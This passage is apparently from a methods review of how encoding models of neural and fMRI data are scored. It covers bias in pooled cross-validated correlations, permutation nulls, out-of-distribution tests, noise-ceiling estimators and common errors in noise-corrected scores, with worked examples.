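If a fold's mean is above the overall mean, its prediction is below it, by 1/(K − 1) of the distance. Every image in the fold gets the same prediction. Let *B* be the sum of squares between folds, which is the sum over images of (ȳₖ − ȳ)², and let *T* be the total sum of squares of the responses around ȳ. The covariance sum between predictions and responses is −*B*/(K − 1), and the sum of squares of the predictions is *B*/(K − 1)². The correlation is therefore

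$$r=\frac{-B/(K-1)}{\sqrt{T\,B/(K-1)^2}}=-\sqrt{\frac{B}{T}}.$$

When the folds are random, *B*/*T* has an expected value of (K − 1)/(*N* − 1), so

$$r\approx-\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{N-1}}.$$

For 8 folds and 720 images, this is −√(7/719) = −0.10. For leave-one-out, K = *N* and the result is −1. Folds made of whole runs have a larger *B* if the runs differ in their average response, so the bias is stronger than the formula for random folds predicts.

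Leutenegger's mean-predicting model scored −0.091, −0.088 and −0.097 in the three subjects, an average of −0.092. The formula's −0.099 is slightly too negative for a typical voxel, because the square root of *B*/*T* is usually a little below the square root of the ratio's expected value. The median of the exact distribution is about −0.094, close to the measured −0.092.

Real maps are affected too, to the extent that ridge regression shrinks their predictions towards the fitting-set mean. The table shows how the pooled correlation for 8 folds and 720 images depends on the correlation the map's predictions would have without the shifts in mean.

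| Correlation without the shifts | Spread of the predictions (in SDs of the response) | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.497 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.085 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.025 |

The bias is negligible for a well-predicted voxel but serious for a weakly predicted one, especially with a large α, because the predictions then vary so little that the small shifts between folds make up much of their variation. With 10 folds and 10,000 images, even the mean-predicting map scores only −0.03.

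Pooling can also exaggerate a difference between models, since it usually lowers the worse model's score more. In Leutenegger's THINGS-fMRI analysis at an 8×8 grid, the untrained network scored 0.045 below the trained one with pooled correlations and 0.031 below with fold-wise ones. The direction was the same at every grid size.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied the same effect in general machine learning. On random data, where a fair test should find no predictive ability, ridge regression with leave-one-out had a median R² of −0.016. Their correction removes one more sample from each fitting set, chosen to move that set's mean back towards the overall mean without passing it. This raised the median to −0.009. On 19 real regression datasets, the correction made almost no difference with all the features (R² of 0.44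 either way) and raised R² from 0.15 to 0.17 with only two principal components. Nested cross-validation does not remove the bias, because the bias arises in the outer folds.

Austin and colleagues also found that leave-one-out favours weak penalties, because strongly penalised models make predictions near the mean. They showed this for classification models scored by how well the pooled predictions ranked the cases. Choosing α by squared error is much less affected, because leave-one-out inflates the error of a map that predicts the mean by a factor of only (*N*/(*N* − 1))², which is 1.0002 for 9,000 images. The shortcut that scikit-learn's RidgeCV uses to select α is therefore nearly unaffected when the criterion is squared error.

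Computing the correlation within each fold avoids the problem because a constant shift within a fold does not change its correlation. If a map predicts only the mean, its correlation is undefined in every fold, so software has to assign a value, usually 0. Small folds give noisy correlations, and leave-one-out cannot be scored this way because a correlation needs more than one image. Subtracting the fitting-set mean from the predictions before pooling also works for ridge regression with an unpenalised intercept. Austin and colleagues warn against using it for all models because it pushed scores on random data well above chance for some others.

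The order of averaging also affects the score. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a language study, averaged correlations over targets within each fold and then over folds. The benchmark it used averages each target's correlation over folds and then takes the median over targets. The two methods gave scores that differed by 0.005 to 0.010, which matters when comparing models whose scores are 0.01 apart.

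### Permutation nulls

With pooled predictions, the chance score is below zero. To estimate it, the researcher shuffles the rows of the feature matrix, so that each image gets another image's features, and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of α. Many such shuffles give the permutation null, which is the distribution of scores for features unrelated to the responses. Each shuffle should be the same for all voxels, to preserve the noise they share.

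Leutenegger ran 50 shuffles for one trained and one untrained network in each subject. The average shuffled score was about −0.07, closer to zero than the mean-predicting baseline of −0.092. A likely reason is that some voxels by chance get an α small enough for their predictions to vary within folds, which dilutes the effect of the shifts in mean. The 97.5th percentile of the shuffled scores lay between −0.062 and −0.037.

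The real scores in the first two subjects were between 0.052 and 0.120, far above this range. In the third subject, they were between −0.021 and 0.008. These were also above the null's 97.5th percentile, though without the null a reader might conclude that the networks predicted nothing. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so testing thousands of voxels separately requires many more shuffles.

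Shuffling is too weak a control when neighbouring samples are related, as in films and stories. It destroys the slow changes in the features along with their content, so real features can beat the shuffled ones just by changing slowly. A better null shifts the whole sequence of features in time or uses random features that change at the same speed. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied such controls to brain recordings of people listening to natural speech. Language-model features predicted the recordings better than a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but they never beat both the baseline and the strictest control. Time-shifted features were among the controls that most often predicted the recordings best.

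### How many folds to use

The number of folds sets the size of each fitting set, which affects how well the map predicts. The table shows these effects for 720 images. Its last column gives the pooled correlation of a map that predicts the mean.

| Outer folds | Fitting images | Test images per fold | Pooled correlation of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 360 | 360 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 576 | 144 | −0.07 |
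| 10 | 648 | 72 | −0.11 |
| 720 | 719 | 1 | −1.00 |

Using more outer folds leaves more images for fitting, which usually raises the score on each fold, but each additional fold requires another full fit. With NSD's 10,000 images per person, five folds leave 8,000 for fitting and ten leave 9,000. Two papers that use different numbers of folds can therefore report different scores for the same model and recordings. The number of inner folds has a weaker effect, because researchers use them only to choose α and then refit on all the fitting images. Five or ten outer folds are a reasonable compromise for most datasets.

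### Tests on images of a different kind

Random splitting gives the fitting and test sets the same mixture of images. An out-of-distribution test deliberately makes them differ, to check whether the map still works on a kind of image that was not used to fit it.

In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded multi-unit activity, mainly in IT, from seven monkeys viewing 8,233 natural images. The recordings covered 109 sessions and more than 300,000 image presentations. The researchers measured the hue, contrast, saturation, intensity and colour temperature of every image. For each property, they held out the images in the top quarter, the bottom quarter or a band in the middle, and fitted a ridge regression on the rest. For comparison, they also held out a random 25% of the images. They repeated this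 with features from eight networks, including ResNet-18, a vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2.

Their score is the squared correlation divided by the squared noise ceiling. When the test images were the top quarter for some property, every network scored lower than on randomly chosen images. CLIP dropped the least, keeping 66% of its random-split score on images with a high colour temperature. The vision transformer dropped the most, keeping 20% on highly saturated images. For the unsquared correlation, these figures are 81% and 45%. Scores also fell when the test images were the bottom quarter, and when the features came from an intermediate layer.

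Madan and colleagues then varied how much the test images differed from the fitting images. They picked a random image, ranked the others by how much their ResNet-18 features differed from it, and fitted on images from the nearest 80%. Predictions were best for held-out images from that group, worse for images between the 90th and 95th percentiles, and worst for those beyond the 95th. The average distance from a test image to its closest fitting image correlated with the score at −0.49 across these splits and at −0.45 across the splits by colour, contrast and intensity. This average distance predicted the drop in score better than two standard statistics that compare the whole distributions.

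The result supports the concern about NSD, where most test images have a close neighbour in the fitting set. A score from a random split partly measures how densely the fitting images cover the test images, and the same map could do much worse on a new collection of images.

A drop in score does not show that the network's features are wrong. The ridge weights are reliable only for feature directions that vary among the fitting images. If a network has units for vivid colours and the fitting set contains few vivid pictures, the regression cannot learn how those units relate to a neuron, even if the relation is simple. Some of the drop could also come from the test set. Suppose half of a neuron's response variance is signal, which gives a ceiling of 0.71. If the signal variance is half as large among the held-out images and the noise is unchanged, a perfect model would correlate at 0.58 with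 the responses. Dividing by the original ceiling and squaring gives 0.67 instead of 1. Researchers should therefore estimate the noise ceiling on the same images that they use for the out-of-distribution score.

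## Estimating the noise ceiling from repeated presentations

Researchers estimate the noise ceiling from how much a target's responses vary between repeats of the same picture. Errors in this estimate carry over to the final score, so a ceiling that is 10% too low makes the score 11% too high.

### Repeatable signal plus independent noise

Most estimates assume that the response to image *i* on repeat *j* is the sum of two parts:

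$$y_{ij}=s_i+e_{ij}$$

The signal, *s*ᵢ, is the average response that image *i* would produce over infinitely many repeats. It includes any repeatable part of the response, even parts that a particular model's features can't express. The noise, *e*ᵢⱼ, averages to zero and is independent across repeats.

Averaging *n* repeats leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by *n*. The averaged responses therefore vary across images with variance σ²signal + σ²noise/*n*. A perfect model predicts *s*ᵢ exactly, and its covariance with the averaged response is σ²signal because the noise is unrelated to the signal. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the ceiling:

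$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/n}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/n}}$$

The fraction under the last square root is the reliability. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* proves that no model can score higher. A prediction depends only on the image, so it can covary with the response only through the signal. Among all predictions with the same variance, the one proportional to the signal covaries most with the signal.

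The table gives the ceiling for targets with three signal-to-noise ratios (the standard deviation of the signal divided by that of the noise).

| Repeats averaged | Ratio 0.26 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

This ceiling accounts only for noise in the test responses and assumes that the map from features to responses is exact, as if fitted on unlimited data. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, simulated responses from 128 known features and fitted ridge regressions on those same features. The predictions stayed below the ceiling even with about ten times as many fitting stimuli as features, so a model with exactly the right features can score below 1.

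The estimators come from research on single neurons. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Sahani and Linden, who in 2002 measured how much of a neuron's stimulus-related variance a model captured. In 2004 Hsu, Borst and Theunissen expressed a model's correlation as a fraction of an upper bound, which they computed by splitting the repeats in half. In 2016 Schoppe and colleagues showed how to compute that bound from variances, without splitting the data. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues extended the analysis to fMRI.

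### Split-half correlation

The split-half method measures how well one half of the repeats agrees with the other. For a target with 12 repeats of every image, the steps are:

1. Divide each image's repeats at random into two sets of six and average each set.
2. Correlate the two averages across images.
3. Convert this correlation into the reliability of all 12 repeats.
4. Do the same for many other random divisions and average the reliabilities.
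5. If the result is negative, replace it with zero. Then take the square root.

Step 3 is necessary because each half averages only six repeats, so it is noisier than the full average. Suppose the halves correlate at 0.40. They contain the same signal and independent noise, so their correlation equals the reliability of one half, σ²signal / (σ²signal + noise variance of a half). A reliability of 0.40 means the noise variance in each half is 1.5 times the signal variance, since 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.40. Averaging twice as many repeats halves the noise variance to 0.75 times the signal variance. The reliability of the full set is then 1 / 1.75 = 0.57, and the ceiling is √0.57 = 0.76.

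The Spearman–Brown formula does this conversion in one step. If *ρ* is the reliability of an average, the reliability of an average over *k* times as many repeats is

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula, *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), predicts the reliability of responses averaged over *k* times as many repeats, where *ρ* is the original reliability. With *ρ* = 0.40 and *k* = 2, it gives 0.80 / 1.40 = 0.57. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published work on this problem in 1910 for psychological tests, where people correspond to images and test questions to repeats. There, the formula predicts how much more reliable a longer test would be.

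The formula can also estimate reliability for fewer repeats. If a TVSD site has a reliability of 0.90 over 30 repeats, setting *k* to 1/30 gives a reliability of 0.23 for a single presentation. The site's ceiling is 0.95 on the averaged test images but only 0.48 on images shown once, such as those in the TVSD fitting set.

Three repeats, as in NSD, cannot be split into equal halves. Comparing one repeat with the average of the other two and applying the formula with *k* = 2 gives a slightly wrong answer, such as 0.641 instead of 0.655 when the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.5. Maier and colleagues recommend the variance method, described below, whenever the number of repeats is odd.

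The order of averaging and taking the square root matters for weak signals. Suppose two random divisions give half-to-half correlations of 0.20 and −0.10, which the formula converts to 0.33 and −0.22. Averaging the converted values and then taking the square root gives a ceiling of 0.24. Replacing the negative value with zero and taking both square roots before averaging gives 0.29. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* uses the second method, with a warning that the estimator behaves badly when the correlations are near zero. Maier and colleagues recommend averaging first.

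Randomly dividing the presentations into halves does not compensate for a small number of images. With 100 test images, a half-to-half correlation of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.08. A correlation of 0.40 gives a ceiling of 0.76, which rises to 0.81 if the correlation is one standard error higher and falls to 0.69 if it is one standard error lower. Averaging over recording sites may not remove this error either, because every site's ceiling comes from the same 100 images.

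### The variance method used for NSD

The variance method estimates the noise directly from the differences between repeats. Allen and colleagues apply it to each NSD voxel as follows:

1. Z-score the responses to single presentations within each scanning session, so that their total variance is 1.
2. For each image, compute the variance of its three responses, dividing by 2 (the number of repeats minus 1). Average this over images to get the noise variance.
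3. Subtract the noise variance from 1 to get the signal variance. If the result is negative, use zero.
4. Divide the signal's standard deviation by the noise's to get the signal-to-noise ratio, which they call ncsnr.
5. Compute the reliability for an average of *n* presentations, and take its square root to get the ceiling:

$$\text{ceiling}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{ncsnr}^2}{\text{ncsnr}^2+1/n}}$$

Suppose a voxel's responses are scaled to unit variance, and it responds −0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 to three presentations of one image. The mean is 0.4 and the variance is (0.36 + 0 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.36. If this within-image variance averages 0.80 over all images, the signal variance is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 and the ratio of signal to noise standard deviations is √(0.20 / 0.80) = 0.5. The noise ceiling on the correlation is then √(0.25 / 0.583) = 0.65 for the average of three presentations and √(0.25 / 1.25) = 0.45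 for a single presentation.

Three responses give a poor estimate of the noise for one image, but the average over thousands of images is precise. With 10,000 images, its standard error is about 1% of its value. Dividing by 3 instead of 2 in the second step would wrongly lower the noise variance from 0.80 to 0.53 and raise the ceiling for three presentations from 0.65 to 0.85. This mistake is easy to make because NumPy's variance function divides by the number of values by default.

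The ratio describes a single presentation, so it can be used to compare datasets with different numbers of repeats. Allen and colleagues compared NSD with BOLD5000, another fMRI dataset, using the median voxel in a common visual region. The ratio was 0.260 for the first four NSD subjects and 0.187 for the four BOLD5000 subjects. Averaging n repeats divides the noise variance by n, so one NSD presentation is equivalent to (0.260 / 0.187)² = 1.93 BOLD5000 presentations. A ratio of 0.260 gives a ceiling of 0.41 for three presentations, well below the 0.60 for the typical visual-cortex voxel described earlier, so the typical ceiling on NSD depends heavily on which voxels a study includes.

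The value of *n* must match the responses used for scoring. In *Number of vertices and ROIs* (2023), a forum thread for the Algonauts competition to predict NSD responses, the organisers told an entrant to convert the ratio to a ceiling using the number of presentations averaged for each image, which ranged from one to three. When the number varies, the average of 1/*n* over images replaces 1/*n* in the formula. If half the images have three presentations, a quarter have two and a quarter have one, the average of 1/*n* is 0.54, and a voxel with a ratio of 0.5 has a ceiling of 0.56. Assuming three presentations for every image would give a ceiling of 0.65 and make every model's score for that voxel about 14% too low.

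The ceiling also applies only to the response estimates it was computed from. Allen and colleagues released three versions of the NSD responses, which differ in how they model the blood-flow response and remove noise, and computed ceilings for each. A ceiling from a cleaner version is too high for a noisier one. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (Khosla and Wehbe, 2026) uses the same variance method with three repeats per image.

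### Noise that the repeats share

Both methods treat whatever recurs across repeats of an image as signal, so they overestimate the noise ceiling if part of the noise is the same on every repeat.

Suppose a voxel has a signal variance of 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.8, of which 0.1 is identical on every repeat of the same image. The variance across repeats is then only 0.7, so the variance method estimates a signal variance of 0.3. For three repeats, it gives a ceiling of √(0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/3)) = 0.75. A model that predicts the signal perfectly would correlate with the average response at only √(0.2 / 0.533) = 0.61, so its noise-corrected correlation would be 0.82 instead of 1. The split-half method makes the same error, because the shared noise appears in both halves.

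When an experimenter shows an image several times within one scanning run, slow drifts can add noise that the repeats share. Filtering out slow changes removes much of it. A researcher using the split-half method can also put all repeats from the same run into the same half, so that the halves do not share that run's noise. Noise that many voxels share during a single presentation is harmless here because it does not recur on the next repeat. A change in gaze or heart rate that an image reliably causes is not noise under this definition, since a model could in principle predict it from the image.

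Researchers can also underestimate the noise by measuring it within a run instead of between repeats. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues used simulated fMRI signals to test several estimators, some of which calculated the noise from the residuals of a general linear model. These set the ceiling too high when the noise was correlated across successive scans but was treated as independent, and the error grew with the correlation. When the response itself also varied from run to run, only the split-half method and a variance method based on differences between runs gave the right ceiling on average, though the split-half estimates varied more across simulations.

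They then compared these two methods on 7-tesla recordings of ten people who heard 168 sounds six times each. The split-half ceilings were slightly higher in all ten. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues suggest that six runs may be too few to measure the variance between runs accurately, or that the repeats may not have been fully independent. They recommend the lower estimate in such cases. However, a lower ceiling raises the corrected score, so this choice risks overstating a model's success.

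### Responses that change between repeats

Maier and colleagues examined the opposite error, which arises when the repeatable part of the response is not the same on every repeat. They describe a target's response as a mixture of several latent signals, which are patterns of activity that the stimuli evoke. On repeat *ℓ*, the response to image *t* is

$$y^{(\ell)}_t=b^{(\ell)}+\sum_k w^{(\ell)}_k\,\phi_k(t)+\text{noise}$$

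Here φₖ(*t*) is the value of latent signal *k* for image *t*, *w*ₖ is the weight of that signal in the target's response, and *b* is a constant. The latent signals are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If the weights are the same on every repeat, the model reduces to signal plus independent noise. Weights can change when electrodes shift between sessions, the subject's state changes, or an image becomes familiar. They certainly differ when the "repeats" come from different people who saw the same image.

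Maier and colleagues derived what each estimator gives in this case. The true reliability of the average depends on the mean weights, w̄ₖ, and the average noise variance, σ̄². For a large number of images, the variance method gives

$$\text{estimated reliability}=\frac{\sum_k \bar w_k^2-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(w_k)}{\sum_k \bar w_k^2+\bar\sigma^2/n}$$

The true value is the same fraction without the subtracted term, so the method underestimates the ceiling whenever the weights vary, because it counts the change in the response as noise.

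Suppose a voxel responds to a single latent signal of variance 1, with weight 1.5 when a picture is new and 0.5 when it is familiar, and the noise variance is 4. With one repeat of each kind, the mean weight is 1 and the variance of the weights is 0.25. The true ceiling is √(1 / 3) = 0.58, but the estimate is √(0.75 / 3) = 0.50. With six repeats of each kind, the true ceiling is 0.87 and the estimate is 0.86, because the subtracted term shrinks with more repeats.

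The split-half method has the same bias when the researcher averages over all possible divisions. Its estimate is higher than the variance method's if the two halves vary by different amounts across images, and otherwise the two estimates are equal.

This bias may affect NSD. Its memory task called for a different answer on the first presentation than on the next two, and there are only three presentations to average. Maier and colleagues did not analyse NSD, and they leave open how large such changes are within one person.

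They define signal more broadly than Lage-Castellanos and colleagues, who treated any run-specific part of the response as noise in their simulations. The broader definition makes sense when a fitted map could learn the run-specific change, for example if familiarity weakens a voxel's responses to all pictures. It makes less sense for a chance change in the response to one picture during one run, which no map from the picture could predict.

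To test their formulas, Maier and colleagues used three sets of recordings:

- **THINGS-fMRI:** 1,049 V1 voxels in one person, with 12 repeats of 100 images.
- **THINGS EEG2:** scalp recordings of electrical activity in one person, with 80 repeats of 200 images. Each combination of 17 channels and 100 time points counted as a separate target.
- **Sherlock:** fMRI from 16 people who each watched the same 48-minute television episode once. The analysis covered 296 voxels in V1 and 327 in IT, with 1,976 time points, and treated each viewer as a repeat.

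They also simulated data resembling each set, because the true ceiling is known only in a simulation, and applied the estimators to random subsets of the repeats. The simulations of the two THINGS datasets used constant weights, and in these the split-half and variance estimates matched the true ceiling except when there were few repeats and the ceiling was low. In the Sherlock simulations, where the weights differed between viewers, both estimates were too low. The real recordings gave curves similar in shape to the simulated ones, and the two methods gave nearly the same estimates on them.

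The curves from real recordings can't determine the true ceiling, because simulations with different true ceilings can produce the same curves. When weights vary by an unknown amount, the true ceiling could be anywhere between the estimate and 1.

### Single presentations and comparisons across people

Some studies score a model against single presentations instead of averages. This is common for stories and films, where each person hears or sees the material once and other people supply the only repeats. The ceiling for a single presentation does not depend on the number of repeats, but the estimates do. There are three common estimators:

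- Leave-one-out correlation correlates one repeat with the average of the others.
- Trial-to-mean correlation correlates one repeat with the average of all of them, including itself.
- Leave-one-out prediction fits a linear map from the other repeats to the one left out, often using many voxels, and correlates the prediction with the measured response.

The table shows the expected results for the first two when the signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 4 and the weights are constant. The true ceiling for a single presentation is 0.45.

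| Repeats | Leave-one-out correlation | Trial-to-mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 80 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Leave-one-out correlation underestimates the noise ceiling because the average of the remaining repeats is itself noisy. Trial-to-mean correlation usually overestimates the ceiling because the average includes the repeat's own noise. The trial-to-mean correlation can serve as an upper bound as long as the repeat's noise variance is at least half the average noise variance across repeats.

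When the repeats come from different people, neither estimate converges to the true ceiling, however many people take part. Suppose one person's voxel has weights of 1 and 0 on two latent signals, while the average over the others has weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The cosine similarity between these two sets of weights is 0.8, so both estimates approach 0.8 times the true ceiling, and a ceiling of 0.60 is estimated as 0.48. Trial-to-mean correlation is therefore no longer an upper bound. In the Sherlock simulations, it fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more viewers.

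Leave-one-out prediction avoids this limit in principle, because a fitted map can combine the other people's voxels to match the person left out. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) uses a simpler version, predicting each listener's fMRI responses from the average responses of other people who heard the same story, with the same regression it uses for a language model. Researchers also use prediction from one brain to another as a standard for judging models.

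In the Sherlock data, 296 V1 voxels from each of 15 other viewers would give 4,440 predictors for 1,976 time points, so the map overfits and its predictions get worse. The method Schrimpf and colleagues introduced for Brain-Score in 2021 varies the number of people and extrapolates to an infinite number with the curve 1 − e^(−*n*/τ). This curve levels off quickly and doesn't account for overfitting, both of which make the estimated ceiling too low. Maier and colleagues, who include Schrimpf, suggest that this may be why language models often score above ceilings estimated this way.

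### Weak signals and few images

The split-half and variance methods can also give a ceiling that is too high. For a voxel with almost no signal, chance makes some reliability estimates positive and others negative. Replacing the negative values with zero raises the average. Taking the square root inflates the ceiling further, since it turns a chance reliability of 0.04 into a ceiling of 0.20.

For a voxel with no signal, the variance method would give an average ceiling of about 0.15 with 100 images and 12 repeats, and about 0.05 with 10,000 images and three repeats. This bias falls with the fourth root of the number of images, so a hundred times as many images reduce it only about threefold. For voxels with a clear signal, the bias is much smaller and is inversely proportional to the number of images.

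An average over a brain area mixes voxels with strong and weak signals. Maier and colleagues computed the Sherlock estimates on stretches of different lengths. The estimates settled quickly with length in V1, where the signal is strong, and more slowly in IT, which has more weak voxels.

### Choosing an estimator and reporting the result

Maier and colleagues base their recommendations on whether the responses are averages and whether the repeatable part changes between repeats.

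| Responses to predict | Same response on every repeat | Response changes between repeats or people |
|---|---|---|
| Average over repeats | Variance method, accurate with enough images | Variance method, as a lower bound |
| Single presentation | Leave-one-out correlation as a lower bound, trial-to-mean correlation as an upper bound | Highest of leave-one-out correlation and versions of leave-one-out prediction, as a lower bound |

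For the last case, the researcher has to choose the highest estimate on separate validation data, as when choosing a model's best layer.

The recommendations are based on mathematical results and simulations, which agree qualitatively with three datasets. Maier and colleagues did not test recordings from electrodes inside the brain, such as those in TVSD. The signal-plus-noise model also applies to these recordings, but their responses could vary by a different amount between repeats and sessions.

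When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, one recommendation is to report the score as an interval. The lower end is the uncorrected correlation, which would be the right score if the ceiling were 1. The upper end is the correlation divided by the ceiling's lower bound, capped at 1. For a correlation of 0.45 and a lower bound of 0.60, the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.75. The lower end is very pessimistic for fMRI because it assumes the averaged responses contain no noise. With only three repeats per image, the true score is probably much closer to the upper end unless the responses change a lot between repeats.

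## Correcting the correlation for noise and averaging it over targets

The NSD voxel from the previous section, whose signal has half the standard deviation of its noise, has a reliability of 0.43 for the average of three presentations. Its ceiling is the square root of that, 0.65. If a model's predictions correlate with the averaged responses at 0.36, the noise-corrected correlation is 0.36 / 0.65 = 0.55.

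Squaring a correlation gives a share of variance. In the averaged responses, 43% of the variance is signal and 57% is noise. After the best rescaling, the predictions account for 0.36² = 13% of the total variance. That is 13/43, or 30%, of the variance that a perfect model could explain, which matches the square of the corrected correlation, 0.55². Some papers report the corrected correlation and others report its square, so 0.55 and 0.30 can describe the same result.

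### Dividing by the wrong number

Dividing 0.36 by 0.43 instead of by the square root of 0.43 gives 0.84. Squaring that suggests the model explains 70% of the explainable variance, when the true figure is 30%.

Reliability is the share of variance that a perfect model would explain, so it isn't directly comparable with the model's correlation. The mistake is easy to make because the split-half method produces reliability as a correlation coefficient. Van Bree and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, and their systematic analysis of the literature suggests that the mistaken reading is the most common one among studies that take a ceiling from split-half reliability.

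Dividing by the reliability instead of its square root multiplies the corrected score by 1/√reliability, so it inflates scores most for noisy targets. Suppose a model's true corrected score is 0.55 in two brain areas, one with a reliability of 0.80 and the other with 0.30. The error raises these scores to 0.61 and 1.00, so the model appears to predict the noisier area perfectly. The error hardly matters for very reliable targets. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) fits encoding models to recording sites in TVSD with average reliabilities of 0.92 in V1 and 0.90 in V4, and treats these values as a ceiling on any model. Dividing by 0.92 instead of its square root, 0.96, would raise a score by only 4%.

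The table shows what different denominators do to the example voxel.

| Denominator | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio (ncsnr) | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Reliability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between two half-averages | 0.27 | 1.32 |

The last row omits both the Spearman–Brown formula and the square root. The second row matters for BBScore users because Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari describe the final step of its ridge score as dividing by the "noise ceiling (NCSNR)". The ncsnr can exceed 1, so it is not a ceiling on a correlation. Their slides show no conversion from the ncsnr to a noise ceiling, so users would need to check whether the code performs one.

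### Matching the number of repeats

Using a ceiling computed for the wrong number of repeats also distorts the score. The example voxel's ceiling is 0.65 for averages of three presentations and 0.45 for single presentations. Predictions that correlate at 0.36 with the averages would correlate at about 0.25 with single presentations.

| Responses scored | Raw correlation | Divided by single-presentation ceiling | Divided by three-presentation ceiling |
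|---|---|---|---|
| Single presentations | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Averages of three | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Both matched combinations give 0.55. The mismatched ones give 0.38 and 0.80.

In TVSD, it is easy to use a noise ceiling that doesn't match the responses being scored, because the monkeys saw only the 100 test images more than once. If a site has a reliability of 0.50 for one presentation, its ceiling is 0.71 for a single presentation and 0.98 for an average of 30. Dividing a perfect model's correlation on the images shown once by 0.98 would give a score of 0.72 instead of 1.

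One safe option is to score only the repeated images, after averaging the responses to each image over its repeats. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* does this for all its analyses of the test set. The drawback is that the score is based on only 100 images.

Mahner and colleagues instead score the images shown once. They use five-fold cross-validation, report the raw correlation, and give the median ceilings separately (0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other). These ceilings apply to their scores only if the reliability behind them is for single presentations. They describe it as a split-half reliability averaged over splits, but don't specify whether it is for single presentations.

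The reliability that Mahner and colleagues report appears to refer to single presentations. With a threshold of 0.3, they keep 141 IT sites in monkey N. *Extremely coarse learning objectives* keeps the same number with the same threshold and defines reliability as the average correlation over all 435 pairs of single presentations, so both studies probably used the same reliability values. (Both also keep 157 sites in monkey F, but Mahner and colleagues assign them to IT and the other study to V4, so one of the two may have swapped the labels.) If a reliability of 0.50 referred to averages of 30 presentations instead, the ceiling for a single presentation would be only 0.18.

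Aw and colleagues do not state how many repeats their TVSD ceilings are for. BabyZWM's monkey scores range from 0.88 to 0.94, which would be hard to reach by dividing single-presentation correlations by a 30-repeat ceiling, unless the sites were much more reliable than the one in the example. Dividing correlations with 30-repeat averages by a single-presentation ceiling would inflate the scores, and their description does not rule this out.

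Even with the number of repeats matched, the ceiling may differ between sets of images. Reliability depends on how much the signal varies across images, and it may vary more or less across the 100 test images than across the 22,248 others. Suppose a site's single responses have a noise variance of 0.5, and a total variance of 1.2 across the repeated images but 1.0 across the others. The repeated images give a ceiling of √(0.7/1.2) = 0.76, while the correct ceiling for the others is √(0.5/1.0) = 0.71. A researcher can estimate the second ceiling by taking the noise variance from the repeated images and the total variance from the images being scored. This assumes that the noise is equally strong for both sets, which is only roughly true for neurons, whose firing usually becomes more variable as it increases.

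### Scores above 1

No model can exceed the true ceiling on average, but a corrected score can exceed 1 because it divides one estimate by another, and either can be off. The previous section's target, with a true ceiling of 0.76, could easily get an estimate of 0.69 from 100 images. A model that correlates with that target's responses at 0.72 has a true corrected score of 0.95 (0.72/0.76) but would get 1.04 (0.72/0.69).

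When scores exceed 1 across a whole brain area, the cause is usually systematic. Responses may change between repeats, which makes the estimated ceiling too low, or the model may have been compared with an uncorrected correlation between repeats. *Predicting Brain Responses to Natural Movies with Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth-place entry in a competition for predicting fMRI responses to films. The model combined features from five video, speech and language networks to predict responses in 1,000 cortical regions in each of four people.

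The four people had watched one of the films, the nature documentary *Life*, twice. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues used the correlation between the responses to the two viewings as a simple ceiling. A baseline version of the model scored above this ceiling in most of the brain, except in parts of the early visual cortex that represent the edge of the visual field and in a network involved in directing attention.

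A model can score higher than the correlation between two viewings without being nearly perfect, because that correlation is a reliability and the ceiling is its square root. Suppose the viewings correlate at 0.15 in some region and the model scores 0.19, its average on this film. The ceiling is √0.15 = 0.39, so the model's corrected score is 0.49. In general, a model's raw score exceeds the reliability whenever its corrected score exceeds the ceiling, which is 0.39 in this example.

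Torrico Villanueva and colleagues recognise that their simple ceiling is too low because the second viewing is noisy. They add that published corrections give at best a loose upper bound. This is too pessimistic if the response to the film is the same each time, because the square root of the simple ceiling is then the true ceiling. If people respond differently to a film they have already seen, the corrected value is too low to be an upper bound.

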